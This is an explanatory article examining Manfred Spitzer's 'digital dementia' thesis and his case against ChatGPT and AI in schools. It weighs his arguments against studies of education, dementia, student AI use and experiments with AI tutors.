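# Manfred Spitzer's warnings about ChatGPT and AI in schools and learning

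## Spitzer and the idea of digital dementia

Manfred Spitzer is a German psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Ulm who has written several popular books about the harm he sees in digital media. In his 2012 book *Digitale Demenz* ("digital dementia"), he argued that heavy screen use in youth harms the mind and makes dementia in old age more likely. Since early 2023 he has extended this warning to artificial intelligence, arguing that students who let it write and think for them do not learn, and that schools should keep it out. The best-known AI of this kind is ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce text.

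Spitzer was born in 1958 in Lengfeld, Hesse, and studied medicine, philosophy and psychology at Freiburg. DAI Heidelberg, a cultural institute, introduces him as medical director of psychiatry at Ulm's university hospital and head of a centre for neuroscience and learning that he founded there in 2004. He is also the publisher of *Nervenheilkunde*, a German journal of neurology and psychiatry that carries his editorials. His first book on media, *Vorsicht Bildschirm* (2005), was mostly about television. *Digitale Demenz* (2012), *Cyberkrank!* (2015) and *Die Smartphone-Epidemie* (2018) followed. In *Zehn Jahre Digitale Demenz*, an editorial for the tenth anniversary of *Digitale Demenz*, Spitzer (2022) counts more than 3,000 references across the four books. He also recalls that a neuroscientist friend told him in 2015 he had turned from scientist into activist, and he admits that the remark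 hit a nerve.

### The term and the 2012 book

Spitzer credits the term to South Korea. In an interview with Moroder for the South Tyrolean news site Stol.it, he said that doctors there had noticed, a good 15 years earlier, more and more young adults with poor memory and concentration and flattened emotions. The doctors blamed intensive use of information technology and called the condition digital dementia. In the 2022 editorial he credits Korean scientists instead, and likens the symptoms to mild cognitive impairment, which doctors see in the early stage of dementia. He cites a June 2007 newspaper article from the *Korea Times*. The article is evidence that people used the term, but it does not establish a disease, and digital dementia is not a recognised diagnosis.

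Spitzer defends the word "dementia" by its Latin roots, *de* ("down") and *mens* ("mind"). By this definition, any loss of higher mental abilities counts as dementia, but most readers will think of Alzheimer's disease. The difference matters because Spitzer uses the same label for two quite different claims: that heavy users are forgetful and distracted now, and that they will develop dementia more often some fifty years later.

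According to a summary by DocCheck, a website for medical professionals, the book argues that the brain works like a muscle, growing with use and wasting without it. Spitzer's example is London taxi drivers, who memorise the city's streets and have a larger hippocampus, a brain region that stores memories of places, than a comparison group. On this view, people who leave such work to a device, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, would miss out on that growth. The taxi drivers are decent evidence that intensive learning goes with a larger hippocampus, but not that ordinary people lose brain tissue by using a navigation system.

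*Digitale Demenz* reached the top of the German bestseller list, but reviewers criticized it harshly. Werner Bartens of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found its reasoning bizarre and superficial. The journalist Harald Staun noted that Spitzer had invited doubters to search for the term on Google, where it then had about 8,000 German results. Staun joked that the book must have made many people ill, since the term had over a million results after publication.

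### The height of the fall

Spitzer's argument about old age is more measured than the title. He compares dementia to a descent in which education sets the starting height. A walker coming down from a beach dune is soon at sea level, while a climber coming down from Mount Everest can descend for a long time and still be high up. He says digital media distract young people and disturb their learning, so they are less educated by about age 20 and later mental decline brings them to the level of dementia sooner.

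As an invented example, suppose that ability runs on a scale to 100, that everyone loses two points a year from the age of 60, and that doctors diagnose dementia below 50. A person who peaked at 100 reaches the threshold at 85, and a person who peaked at 90 reaches it at 80. Both decline at the same speed, so the five-year difference comes entirely from the lower peak. Each point lower at the peak brings the diagnosis forward by half a year.

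The argument therefore depends on digital media lowering the level of education people reach, on lower education making dementia start earlier, and on both effects being large enough for digital media to noticeably affect when dementia begins. It does not depend on screens killing nerve cells.

Spitzer's idea is related to what researchers call cognitive reserve. Scientific American describes this as the brain's ability to work around damage by finding other ways to do a task, and traces the idea to a 1988 study of people who had no symptoms of dementia but whose brains showed Alzheimer's-like changes. Cognitive reserve concerns how well the brain tolerates damage, while Spitzer's picture concerns how high a person's mental ability is before decline begins. Under both ideas, people with more education should show symptoms later.

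### Education and dementia

This half of the argument has good support. Spitzer's editorial cites an estimate by the Lancet Commission, an expert group on dementia, that modifiable factors account for 40% of dementia and education in early life for 7%. He calls education the most important of these factors, but his argument would still hold if education were only one of several.

The largest study he cites is by Foverskov and colleagues, who followed 477,421 Danish men born between 1939 and 1959. The army had tested their mental ability at 18, and registers recorded their education by 30 and any dementia after 60. Compared with men who had more than 13 years of education, those with fewer than ten developed dementia 34% more often, and those in between 21% more often. After adjustment for ability at 18, the differences shrank to 12% and 10%. Ability at 18 therefore statistically accounted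 for roughly two-thirds of the least educated men's added risk. This does not refute Spitzer's argument, since childhood learning presumably shapes ability at 18, but so do genes and family, and the study cannot separate their effects.

Kremen and colleagues compared the mental ability of American men who had served in the military at about 20 and again at about 62. After accounting for the early score, further education, demanding jobs and intellectual hobbies explained less than 1% of the differences in the later one. They suggested that the gains from education level off in early adulthood, which fits Spitzer's emphasis on youth, though they measured mental ability and not dementia. A 2020 review by Lövdén and colleagues comes closest to the image of the dune and the mountain. They concluded that more educated people have higher ability throughout adult life but decline at nearly the same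 rate as others, and that they may reach the threshold for dementia less often because they start from a higher level.

The comparison is between people with different amounts of schooling, and the Danish men left school before classrooms had computers, so this evidence is not about screens. Nobody has measured how the risk of dementia fifty years later changes for a pupil who finishes the same school with slightly worse marks because of a phone.

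### Digital media and learning

Spitzer's best evidence that devices disturb learning comes from classrooms. In a randomised trial at the US military academy at West Point, students assigned by chance to classes without computers learned significantly more than those in classes with them. In a study of more than 130,000 pupils at 90 schools in the London area, learning improved where schools banned phones. American students with laptops spent a third of class time on activities such as shopping, chat and videos, and the more they did so, the worse their grades were. The time they spent using laptops for the lesson had no correlation with learning.

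For younger children, Spitzer cites a Canadian study that followed more than 2,500 children from age two to five. More screen time at one age was associated with poorer development at the next, but the researchers did not find that poorer development was followed by more screen time. He takes this as proof that screen time causes poorer development. The result counts against the explanation that slower children simply watch more, but another factor, such as family strain, could still cause both.

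The most systematic challenge came in 2014, when the psychologists Appel and Schreiner published *Digitale Demenz*, a review named after the book. They checked nine popular claims about computers and the internet against meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In the meta-analysis they used for learning, which covered 45 experiments, teaching that combined online work with a teacher in the room beat ordinary teaching by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Purely online teaching did about as well as ordinary teaching. Pupils who wrote on a computer produced better texts than pupils who wrote by hand. Appel and Schreiner did accept that violent games increase aggression slightly and that television is associated with slightly higher body weight.

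The review has two limitations. Most participants in the online-learning experiments were adults, and they often spent more time on the material than the comparison groups did. Dementia is also not among the nine claims, so the review, despite its title, cannot refute Spitzer on dementia itself. It is relevant to his premise that digital media harm education.

Spitzer answered in the same journal in 2015 with *Über vermeintliche neue Erkenntnisse zu den Risiken und Nebenwirkungen digitaler Informationstechnik*, arguing that newer individual studies represented the state of knowledge better than the meta-analyses did. Appel and Schreiner replied in *Leben in einer digitalen Welt* (2015), accusing him of reading correlations as causes, picking studies that suited him and citing brain research with little bearing on media. One of their examples was his use of an evaluation of school laptops.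 He had quoted its finding that pupils with laptops tended to be less attentive, but left out that laptop pupils in two of Germany's non-academic types of secondary school improved more in German than pupils in traditional classes.

They also pointed to an experiment that Spitzer had co-written. It showed that sixth-graders learned fractions better with mathematics software, provided that the software was part of ordinary lessons. This seems to me<br>

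to be where the two sides are closer than they sound. A laptop open to the whole internet distracts students, and a program built into a lesson by a teacher can help them. "Digital media" is too broad a category to have one effect on learning.

### From outrage to mainstream?

Spitzer subtitled his 2022 editorial "Vom Shitstorm zum Mainstream". He recalls insults and death threats after a television appearance in 2012, and says that scientists have since come to accept his thesis. He bases this on work by Kremen, Foverskov and Lövdén. That work examined education and ageing, not digital media, so it supports only the part of his argument that critics had least reason to dispute.

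He also cites a 2022 paper by Manwell and colleagues that does concern screens. They predict that dementia cases will rise four- to sixfold between 2060 and 2100 because today's 17- to 19-year-olds spend about six hours a day on mobile devices. The people this forecast concerns are still young, and US health authorities expect cases only to double. The term "digital dementia" has spread. *Understanding Digital Dementia and Cognitive Impact in the Current Era*, a 2024 review, uses it and lists both gains in children's cognitive skills and creativity and harms from excessive use.

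In a footnote to the editorial, Spitzer mentions an American study that fits his thesis badly. It found that sitting in front of the television raised the likelihood of dementia, but sitting at a computer did not. A later, larger study, *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025), compared the digital dementia hypothesis with a rival called technological reserve, the idea that using digital devices helps to preserve mental ability. It pooled 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50, whose average age was 68.7 at the start. Among people who used digital technology, the odds of cognitive impairment were 58% lower (an odds ratio of 0.42) and the rate of decline over time was 26% lower (a hazard ratio of 0.74).

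The association could arise because people whose minds are failing give up their devices, or because richer and healthier people use more of them. In a research brief, Benge and Scullin (2026) list the factors they examined, including socioeconomic status, health and social support. The association held up when they allowed for such differences, but the studies are observational and they leave the direction of causation open.

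Benge said in a UT Austin release that technology use was associated with better brain health, "far from causing 'digital dementia.'" That is a fair reading for older adults, but the people studied grew up without smartphones or the internet and had finished their education before they used either. The meta-analysis therefore does not test Spitzer's argument, which is about what happens to learning before the age of 20.

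### From digital media to AI

Spitzer applied the idea to AI in "Von der künstlichen Intelligenz zur digitalen Demenz" ("From artificial intelligence to digital dementia"), a lecture he gave in South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking province in northern Italy. Neither Stol.it's report of the lecture nor Moroder's interview is dated. Autumn 2024 is a reasonable guess because the South Tyrol Alzheimer association, of which Moroder is vice-president, chose AI and dementia as the theme of its World Alzheimer's Day event that year, according to another Stol.it article. That article does not mention Spitzer, so the link is an inference.

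In the lecture, Spitzer said that all learning, especially at school, protects against dementia, and repeated that everything depends on how high a person's mental ability is when the decline begins. He said that digital media keep young people from thinking for themselves, and he hoped that schools would not use AI. But he praised AI's speed in drug development and said that it already surpasses human intelligence in many fields, though it needs controls and regulation.

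He also told the audience that IQs are falling in highly developed countries, and called this proven. Stol.it's report cites no study for the claim. Even if scores are falling, that alone would not show that screens or AI caused it. Appel and Schreiner raised the same objection in 2015 to Spitzer's linking of the spread of the internet with a decline in civic engagement, noting that two trends can occur together without one causing the other.

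The argument about AI is the same as the one about screens, and its last step, from education to dementia, is equally sound in both. But it is not yet known whether AI lowers the level of education that students reach, and no study appears to connect AI use with dementia directly. In *How You Use AI Could Weaken Brain Defense Against Dementia* (2026), the researcher Ming warns that people who rely on ChatGPT to think for them could lose cognitive skills. She also says that nobody has linked AI use to dementia in a biomarker study, which would look for physical signs of disease. A pupil who was 15 when ChatGPT came out will turn 65 in about 2072.

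## Why Spitzer says students who use AI do not learn

Spitzer expects AI to lower the level of education students reach because of how he thinks the brain learns. Spitzer (2025), in *KI in der Schule* ("AI in school"), an editorial for *Nervenheilkunde*, gives the fullest version of the argument. It has four steps:

1. The brain does not first process information and then learn it. It always does both at once.
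2. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, grow when the brain uses them and shrink when it does not.
3. AI does mental work that students would otherwise do themselves.
4. Their brains therefore do not do that work, and they do not learn.

Spitzer calls the first step a fact known for decades, not a theory. He concludes that when people let something else write for them, "nothing happens", and that the same is true when they let it think for them.

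Spitzer's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. If the brain learns from everything it processes, a student also learns something from reading ChatGPT's answer. The student misses practice in whatever the AI did, such as finding reasons, putting them in order and choosing the words. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the lesson and on what the student does with the time saved. Evidence that synapses change can't settle the question, because they change with every kind of learning, including learning to write good instructions for a chatbot. Applied strictly, the argument would also rule out dictionaries and calculators.

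In an earlier editorial, *ChatGPT*, Spitzer (2023) wrote that nobody learns to play football or the saxophone by talking about it, and that schools do not "integrate" cars into sports lessons. He repeated both comparisons in 2025 and added that cars make people move less, with the known effects on health. The car comparison fits a student who has ChatGPT write an essay, because in both cases the exercise was the purpose of the task. It fits poorly when a student asks ChatGPT what is wrong with a draft, which is closer to having a football coach criticise a shot that the player still takes.

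### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The 2023 editorial is mostly about what ChatGPT is, how it makes up facts and sources, and why only people can take responsibility for a text. Schools come up near the end, where Spitzer objects that nobody has shown any benefit from bringing ChatGPT into lessons and calls chatbots "quite obviously unsuitable" for people who want to learn to express their own thoughts. In the title of chapter 10 of his book *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Spitzer (2023) also lists the loss of homework among AI's social consequences, next to prejudice, manipulation and the loss of truth.

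By November 2025, Spitzer was focusing entirely on school. He had broadened his claim from writing to learning in general and added the account of synapses, a long section on cheating and the first experiments. He also tied the argument to digital dementia, reasoning that because education protects against dementia, anything that interferes with "brain training" has no place in school. He now concluded that schools must not use AI, whereas in 2023 he had called chatbots unsuitable for learners.

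### Writing as a form of thinking

Spitzer's most persuasive argument is that writing is itself an important form of thinking. He says a thought in the head is not the same as a thought on paper, as anyone who has tried to write down a long thought clearly knows. He cites Walter Ong's *Orality and Literacy*, a 1982 book about how writing changed human thought. He also gives the example of vocabulary cards, saying that a pupil who writes a word down has already remembered part of it. He sees an essay as an exercise in thinking for oneself, so a pupil who asks an expert or ChatGPT has not done the exercise.

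He offers no experiment for this, but the paper he attacks contains better evidence. That paper, *Large Language Models und ihre Potenziale im Bildungssystem*, is by the SWK (Ständige Wissenschaftliche Kommission), a commission of 16 education researchers that advises Germany's state education ministers. The paper cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Graham and colleagues, in which writing activities had medium-sized effects on what pupils learned in various subjects and grades. The commission warns that if a language model does this writing, it may undermine learning in those subjects. It adds that when models take over writing too early, they hinder pupils' writing skills and may even stop them from developing.

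Spitzer also points out that more German ninth-graders missed the minimum standards in reading and spelling in a 2022 survey than in 2015. That is a good reason to have them write more, but ChatGPT can hardly explain the change, since it came out late in 2022.

### Why experts may use AI

Spitzer is not against AI in general. He began working with neural networks more than 30 years ago and used them to study delusions and disordered thinking. In his 2023 book, he predicts that people who use AI will replace people who do not. In the interview with Moroder, he said that AI would change every aspect of medicine and improve it. Brain scanners already provide a finding along with the image, he said, and an AI might one day talk to a new patient for two or three hours and give the doctor a summary.

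He accepts these uses because experts can check the output. In a test he cited in 2023, ChatGPT fixed 31 of 40 errors in computer programs. He says this works because a programmer sees at once whether the program runs. In another of his examples, biologists let neural networks "hallucinate" proteins that do not exist in nature, then made some of them in the laboratory and confirmed that they worked. Spitzer concludes that experts can use even hallucinations, but ordinary users cannot. He told Moroder that telling true from false requires knowledge of the subject, and that there is no general "media competence" for it.

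The SWK largely agrees. It says that language models do not make knowledge obsolete, and that students need broad knowledge of a subject to judge a model's output. Teachers cannot assume that weaker students have this knowledge. But the SWK also calls skilled use of AI an important competence for the future and wants schools to teach it. Spitzer's prediction about who will replace whom supports teaching it, at least once pupils know enough.

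The line between experts and learners is also less clear than Spitzer suggests. A 17-year-old may know enough to catch a chatbot's mistakes in history but not in chemistry. And if unused synapses shrink, as Spitzer argues, a radiologist who only glances over the AI's findings should get worse at reading scans, and a trainee might never get good at it. Spitzer ought to worry about this, but he describes with approval a radiologist who takes one more look and is finished.

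### The dispute with the SWK

The SWK published its paper on 17 January 2024, according to the *Handlungsempfehlung für die Bildungsverwaltung zum Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz in schulischen Bildungsprozessen*, recommendations in which the KMK's education ministers take up the paper's ideas. In the sentence that provoked Spitzer, the SWK credits language models with "particular potential" to promote cognitive activation (getting students to think hard about the material), elaboration (processing it deeply) and collaboration.

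Drawing on research on learning, the SWK argues that students do not learn much by only taking in information; they also have to produce something and work with others. A chatbot can give them feedback on the spelling and coherence of their texts, suggest an outline or explain a difficult passage in simpler language, even outside lessons. Ideally, the commission says, students stay in charge and use AI as a tool for thinking.

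Spitzer objects that the SWK nowhere gives a reason for its claim. This is not quite right, since it cites *ChatGPT for Good*, a 2023 paper from Munich by Kasneci, Sessler and colleagues. But that is a position paper, and the SWK admits that there were no firm findings yet on how language models affect learning, so Spitzer is right that it had no data for the claim. However, he does not quote the next sentence, in which the SWK raises essentially his own objection, warning that students may have the AI make finished products and so hand over the activities that help them learn.

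Spitzer says that pupils who use ChatGPT to produce texts outsource both the thinking and the writing, which is the exact opposite of cognitive activation. He is right about those pupils, but his objection does not apply to a pupil who gets feedback on her own text, which is one of the SWK's main examples.

On elaboration, Spitzer uses the SWK's own caveats against it. The commission concedes that a chatbot does not know a pupil's abilities and misunderstandings, the goals of the curriculum or the teaching steps that lead to them. It also mentions invented facts and prejudices in the output. The lack of knowledge about the pupil is a serious limitation, because a tutor who does not know what a pupil has misunderstood cannot choose the right next exercise. But the SWK was describing the chatbots of December 2023, and Spitzer repeated the description almost two years later without updating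 it. He also rejects the idea that AI could make pupils more creative, arguing that if the AI is creative, the pupils are not, and that no solid data support the idea.

Spitzer's objection is strongest on collaboration. The SWK includes it in the claim but says almost nothing about how a chatbot would get pupils to work with each other. Spitzer's counter-evidence is weak, though. He argues that smartphones make pupils lonely and that an AI "learning companion" takes the place of a human one. But teenagers' phone use is poor evidence of what happens when a class works with a chatbot together, and the SWK states that language models cannot replace teachers' expertise.

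Spitzer also quotes the SWK as saying that stronger pupils in particular can use language models well, and takes this as its view of who benefits. But in the paper, the SWK contrasts this with the possibility that the models help weaker pupils, such as poor spellers or recent immigrants, and calls the question open.

The SWK concluded that a ban would be neither appropriate nor realistic. Spitzer complains that the ministers and their advisers have not responded to criticism of AI in schools. He says that at a conference Saxony's education minister organised in Dresden in August 2025, every other speaker saw the future of schools in digital media and AI, and none of them presented any data.

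### AI and cheating

Spitzer's other main charge is that AI tempts students to pass off its work as their own. In July 2025 a 17-year-old from Pforzheim, in south-west Germany, wrote to him that his class routinely used ChatGPT, even to solve exercises. He found this exciting at first, but then noticed that his thinking, creativity and concentration were getting worse, and that he often did tasks half-heartedly because he knew the AI would do them. Spitzer says he gets emails like this almost every day.

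Spitzer cites similar accounts from the United States. A high-school student in New York described in *The Atlantic* how a classmate pasted a whole chapter about Frederick Douglass into ChatGPT and got the kind of comments that pupils hand in for a grade. Ian Bogost, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis, reported on a Florida teacher so demoralised by cheating that he wanted to leave for a job in the tech industry. After ChatGPT's first year at American colleges, Bogost wrote that teachers could hardly tell legitimate use from cheating.

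Spitzer also cites two surveys of undergraduates. In a Harvard survey of 326 students, 273 gave usable answers. Of these, 87.5% used AI, more than half used it to write essays, and more than 30% feared that ChatGPT was giving others an unfair advantage. In a British survey of 1,041 students, 92% used AI, up from 66% a year earlier, and just under 20% had put AI-generated text directly into their work.

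The testimony is good evidence that students cheat and that some of them are unhappy about it. The Pforzheim letter also suggests how AI could harm learning, since the pupil stopped trying because he knew he could. But nobody tested his knowledge or concentration before and after, and he wrote to Spitzer because he already agreed with him. Pupils who learned something with ChatGPT's help would have no such reason to write.

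The surveys measure use, not learning. In the British figures, more than seven in ten students used AI but did not report pasting its text into their work. Some of them may have asked for explanations, and others may have reworded an essay that ChatGPT wrote. Students may also be reluctant to admit cheating. Middendorf (2025) makes this point about surveys of German teenagers in *Der didaktische Minderwert und der didaktische Mehrwert von KI*. In those surveys, about a quarter used AI to do their homework. In the most recent survey, about half of 12- to 17-year-olds said they mainly used it to find information and have terms and concepts explained.

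Spitzer admits that pupils skipped their homework decades ago too, but he says they at least copied it from each other at the last minute and so practised social behaviour and working under pressure. He takes this point from the New York student's essay, and neither has evidence for it beyond their own experience.

### One essay written in two ways

Suppose a teacher asks for an essay on whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote. Anna pastes the question into ChatGPT and hands in the answer. Ben writes a draft himself, asks ChatGPT which of his claims lack a reason, and then rewrites the essay.

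Spitzer's argument applies to Anna because ChatGPT found the reasons, ordered them and put them into words, so she practised none of this. Ben did all of it himself and then had to rethink his weakest claims, so the argument does not apply to him. If the brain learns by processing, he should learn at least as much as a pupil who writes one draft and stops.

Kasneci, who coordinated the Munich position paper, recommended uses like Ben's early on. In *ChatGPT can lead to greater equity in education* (2023), an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, she described a tool her team had built that comments on pupils' essays, for example by advising them to keep to one verb tense. She said pupils could also use AI as a study partner before an exam. She opposed bans but said researchers still had to find out more about how language models affect learning. In the position paper,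 she and her colleagues call for a clear teaching approach that emphasises critical thinking and fact-checking.

Middendorf turns the difference between Anna and Ben into a rule. He calls AI use substitutive if it replaces the learning the teacher intended, and complementary if it adds to it. Feedback on a pupil's own work is complementary if the pupil thinks about it instead of just accepting it. Much depends on the purpose of the assignment, so Ben may let the AI draw a chart from data he collected unless the lesson is about drawing charts. Middendorf is stricter than the SWK about ideas, and says that a pupil who lets AI suggest them for a presentation gives up his own creativity. Spitzer agrees with him on this. The foreword to the Vodafone Stiftung's *KI in der Bildung* (2026) contains a similar warning, that AI could replace learning if pupils use it mainly to get quick results.

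These positions show a gap in Spitzer's argument, because he treats all students' use of AI as if it were like Anna's. They are general positions, not replies to him. The Munich paper came out before his 2023 editorial, and Middendorf does not mention him.

Spitzer's best answer is that students will choose Anna's way. He cites a 2025 *New York Times* article by Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University who advised professors there on AI. Shirky and his colleagues had encouraged students to use ChatGPT for practice tests, new ideas and feedback, expecting this to persuade them to give up lazy use, but it did not. A philosophy professor followed advice from Shirky's office to talk to his students about how AI could harm their learning. They listened politely, but several still had AI write their papers. Even good students who cared about the subject stopped working out for themselves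 what they wanted to say. Spitzer adds that when teachers allowed AI but asked students to criticise its output, the students had AI write the criticism too. Ben could likewise ask ChatGPT to fix the weaknesses it had found.

Shirky's article is one administrator's account, and the passages Spitzer quotes do not include how many students behaved this way. But Shirky had promoted good uses of AI himself, so he had little reason to report that this failed. His account also changes Spitzer's argument from the claim that a brain cannot learn with AI to the more plausible claim that students who are free to choose often take the easy way, especially when they work alone. Shirky concluded that teachers need new ways to make students do the mental work of writing. Spitzer concludes that schools must not use AI at all, which would also stop a teacher from having students write their own drafts and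 then use ChatGPT to question those drafts.

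## What studies of AI and learning have found

Most of Spitzer's case against AI in schools is an argument about the brain, backed by testimony from pupils and teachers. His 2025 editorial also cites three studies, though he admits that researchers had published very little on AI and education by then.

### A survey and a search task

Michael Gerlich of the SBS Swiss Business School surveyed and interviewed 666 people of different ages and levels of education. According to Spitzer, those who used AI more often were worse at critical thinking, and Gerlich attributed this to their being less mentally engaged when they used it. Younger participants relied on AI more and scored lower in critical thinking. People with more education scored higher, however much they used AI.

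This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, with people who dislike weighing arguments turning to ChatGPT more often. Age could also explain part of it, if young people use more AI and score lower for unrelated reasons. Gerlich's finding about mental engagement doesn't establish the cause, because it comes from the same survey.

Gerlich is less opposed to AI than Spitzer. Interviewed for *Macht Künstliche Intelligenz unsere Kinder dumm?* (Schnydrig and Schuppisser, 2025), he said that a calculator takes over an isolated task, whereas ChatGPT reaches into the core of thinking. That distinction is a decent answer to the objection that Spitzer's argument would also rule out calculators. Gerlich thinks AI is especially risky for young people who have not yet learned to think critically. But he also said that in a study he had not yet published, ChatGPT could improve critical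 thinking if people first worked out what they wanted to know instead of pasting in the exam question.

The second study provides stronger evidence about cause and effect. Researchers from Munich and Augsburg randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google and make a recommendation. The ChatGPT group had a much lower mental load but gave weaker arguments for their recommendations.

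The students were randomly assigned to a tool, so the tool probably caused the difference. But the researchers judged a recommendation that students produced with the tool's help, and Spitzer mentions no later test of what they knew about sunscreen. All the students used a digital tool, so the experiment cannot show that they would have done better with a textbook.

### The MIT study

Spitzer gives the most space to a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). The participants were 23 years old on average and came from five universities in Boston. For three sessions, one group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched, so that ChatGPT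 users wrote unaided and unaided writers used ChatGPT.

The researchers calculated how strongly the signals at different electrodes were connected. Connectivity was strongest in people who used no tools, weaker in search engine users and weakest in ChatGPT users. Spitzer reports this correctly and concedes that the study was small and still under review.

Spitzer's account of the participants' memory is less careful. He writes that 15 of the 18 unaided writers (83.3%) could quote from the essay they had just written, and that nobody in the ChatGPT group could do so correctly. He does not say which session these figures come from. He concludes that students cannot remember their own texts, but Kosmyna and colleagues make a weaker claim in their abstract, that ChatGPT users "struggled to accurately quote their own work".

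Spitzer also says that experts assessed the essays and that teachers found the ChatGPT texts "soulless". He leaves out that the researchers also used an AI judge. He concludes from the teachers' comments that AI makes texts less well written. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues consider this an open question in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) and ask for a more systematic comparison of the teachers' and the AI's scores to find out whether ChatGPT improves writing, makes it worse or just changes it.

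Spitzer does not mention what happened to the unaided writers who switched to ChatGPT in the fourth session. According to the abstract, they had better recall, and their brain activity resembled that of search engine users. This is close to what Ben did with his essay on the voting age, writing first and consulting ChatGPT afterwards. I would not<br>

put much weight on it, though. The group was tiny, and its members had already written about the same topics. Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper contradicts itself on quoting in this session: the results section has the former ChatGPT users doing better, and the discussion has them doing worse.

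They also criticize the statistics. They estimate a study of this design would need about 159 participants. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes and did not explain clearly how they corrected for chance findings. With the usual threshold of 5%, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results even if there were no real differences. Kosmyna and colleagues also call a connection "significant" when it was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of such connections does not measure how hard a brain is working.

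Search engine users quoted their essays about as well as people who used no tools. Stanković and colleagues see this as a problem for the idea that people build up a "cognitive debt" as they hand more work to a tool. The result is compatible with Spitzer's view that AI is worse than a search engine, but does not support his older view that digital media in general harm learning.

The neuropsychologist Hennric Jokeit raised a more basic objection in the article by Schnydrig and Schuppisser. Writing by hand also takes more brain activity than typing, he said, but hardly anyone would give up the keyboard for that reason. More activity may mean more intensive training, but it does not follow that people who make less effort lose their abilities. The EEG results therefore support Spitzer's claim that AI takes mental work off people, but not the next step in his argument, that they fail to learn.

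None of the three studies tested schoolchildren over a school year.

### An experiment in Turkish high schools

Better evidence for Spitzer's warnings comes from an experiment he does not discuss, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025 as *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. A 2026 survey of such experiments, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gives the main results.

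The researchers had 839 Turkish high-school students practise mathematics on an online platform. Some could use ordinary GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Others could use a version instructed to act as a tutor and withhold direct answers. A control group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

Access to AI improved the students' results during practice, but in the exam, students who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, this drop would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 58th place. Students who had used the tutor version scored 0.01 standard deviations lower, practically the same as the control group.

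The result for ordinary GPT-4 is what Spitzer would predict. Students got more problems right because the AI did part of the work, but afterward they could do less on their own. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought the AI was helping.

The tutor version is harder for Spitzer to explain. It used the same language model for the same kind of practice, but with instructions that made students do more of the work, and the harm nearly disappeared. A school deciding whether to buy such a tutor would want to see a gain in what students can do alone, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the safeguards in this experiment only reduced a loss.

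Signs of similar harm also appear outside experiments. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with learning software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on questions they answered under supervision. Nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT, so other changes may have contributed.

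### Trials of AI tutors

Several experiments have found that AI tutors can help. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which Harvard students took one physics lesson in a well-designed class and another with an AI tutor built for the course. They learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, according to a test given immediately afterwards. In eleven schools in Ghana, pupils who used an AI mathematics tutor on WhatsApp twice a week improved by about 0.36 standard deviations more than those who did not.

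Google DeepMind and Eedi, a mathematics platform, tested a more closely supervised AI tutor in five British secondary schools. When a pupil's answer revealed a misconception, a chat opened in which an AI drafted replies and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), this approach corrected misconceptions as well as human tutors did alone. The trial measured only immediate effects, and because a human tutor checked every message, it provides little evidence about pupils using a chatbot alone.

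Oreopoulos and Low's trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They believe it is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in public schools. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, together with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but does not give answers. In those grades, pupils who were behind in mathematics used both in their daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which included worksheets and software without a conversational AI.

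The grades that had Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The estimated gain was 0.14 for a pupil who took part for the whole second year. But earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor had found similar benefits per hour of practice, so the exercises alone could explain the improvement.

The pupils hardly used the tutor. Almost all of them tried it at least once, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days. Pupils usually didn't ask for help in sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the rest were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the technology was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that "most students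 don't use it that way."

The Khanmigo trial partly supports Spitzer's suspicion that pupils avoid effort. Many pupils ignored Khanmigo because it would not do the work for them. Yet two years with an AI tutor in the classroom did not lower their scores, whereas one would expect lower scores if AI harmed learning in general. These pupils were behind in mathematics, and Spitzer argues that digital media in class harm weak pupils most. But because they used the tutor so little, the trial can't show whether regular conversations with it would have helped or harmed them.

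*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in the same district, which tested whether it helps to build the tutor into the exercises. The researchers varied whether pupils had access to the tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. Pupils with AI help were more likely to get the next question right, but a week later the benefit was small and uncertain. The most encouraging results came when pupils had AI help and had to get several answers right in a row before moving on. Without AI, this rule made pupils practise until they succeeded but did not improve what they remembered later.

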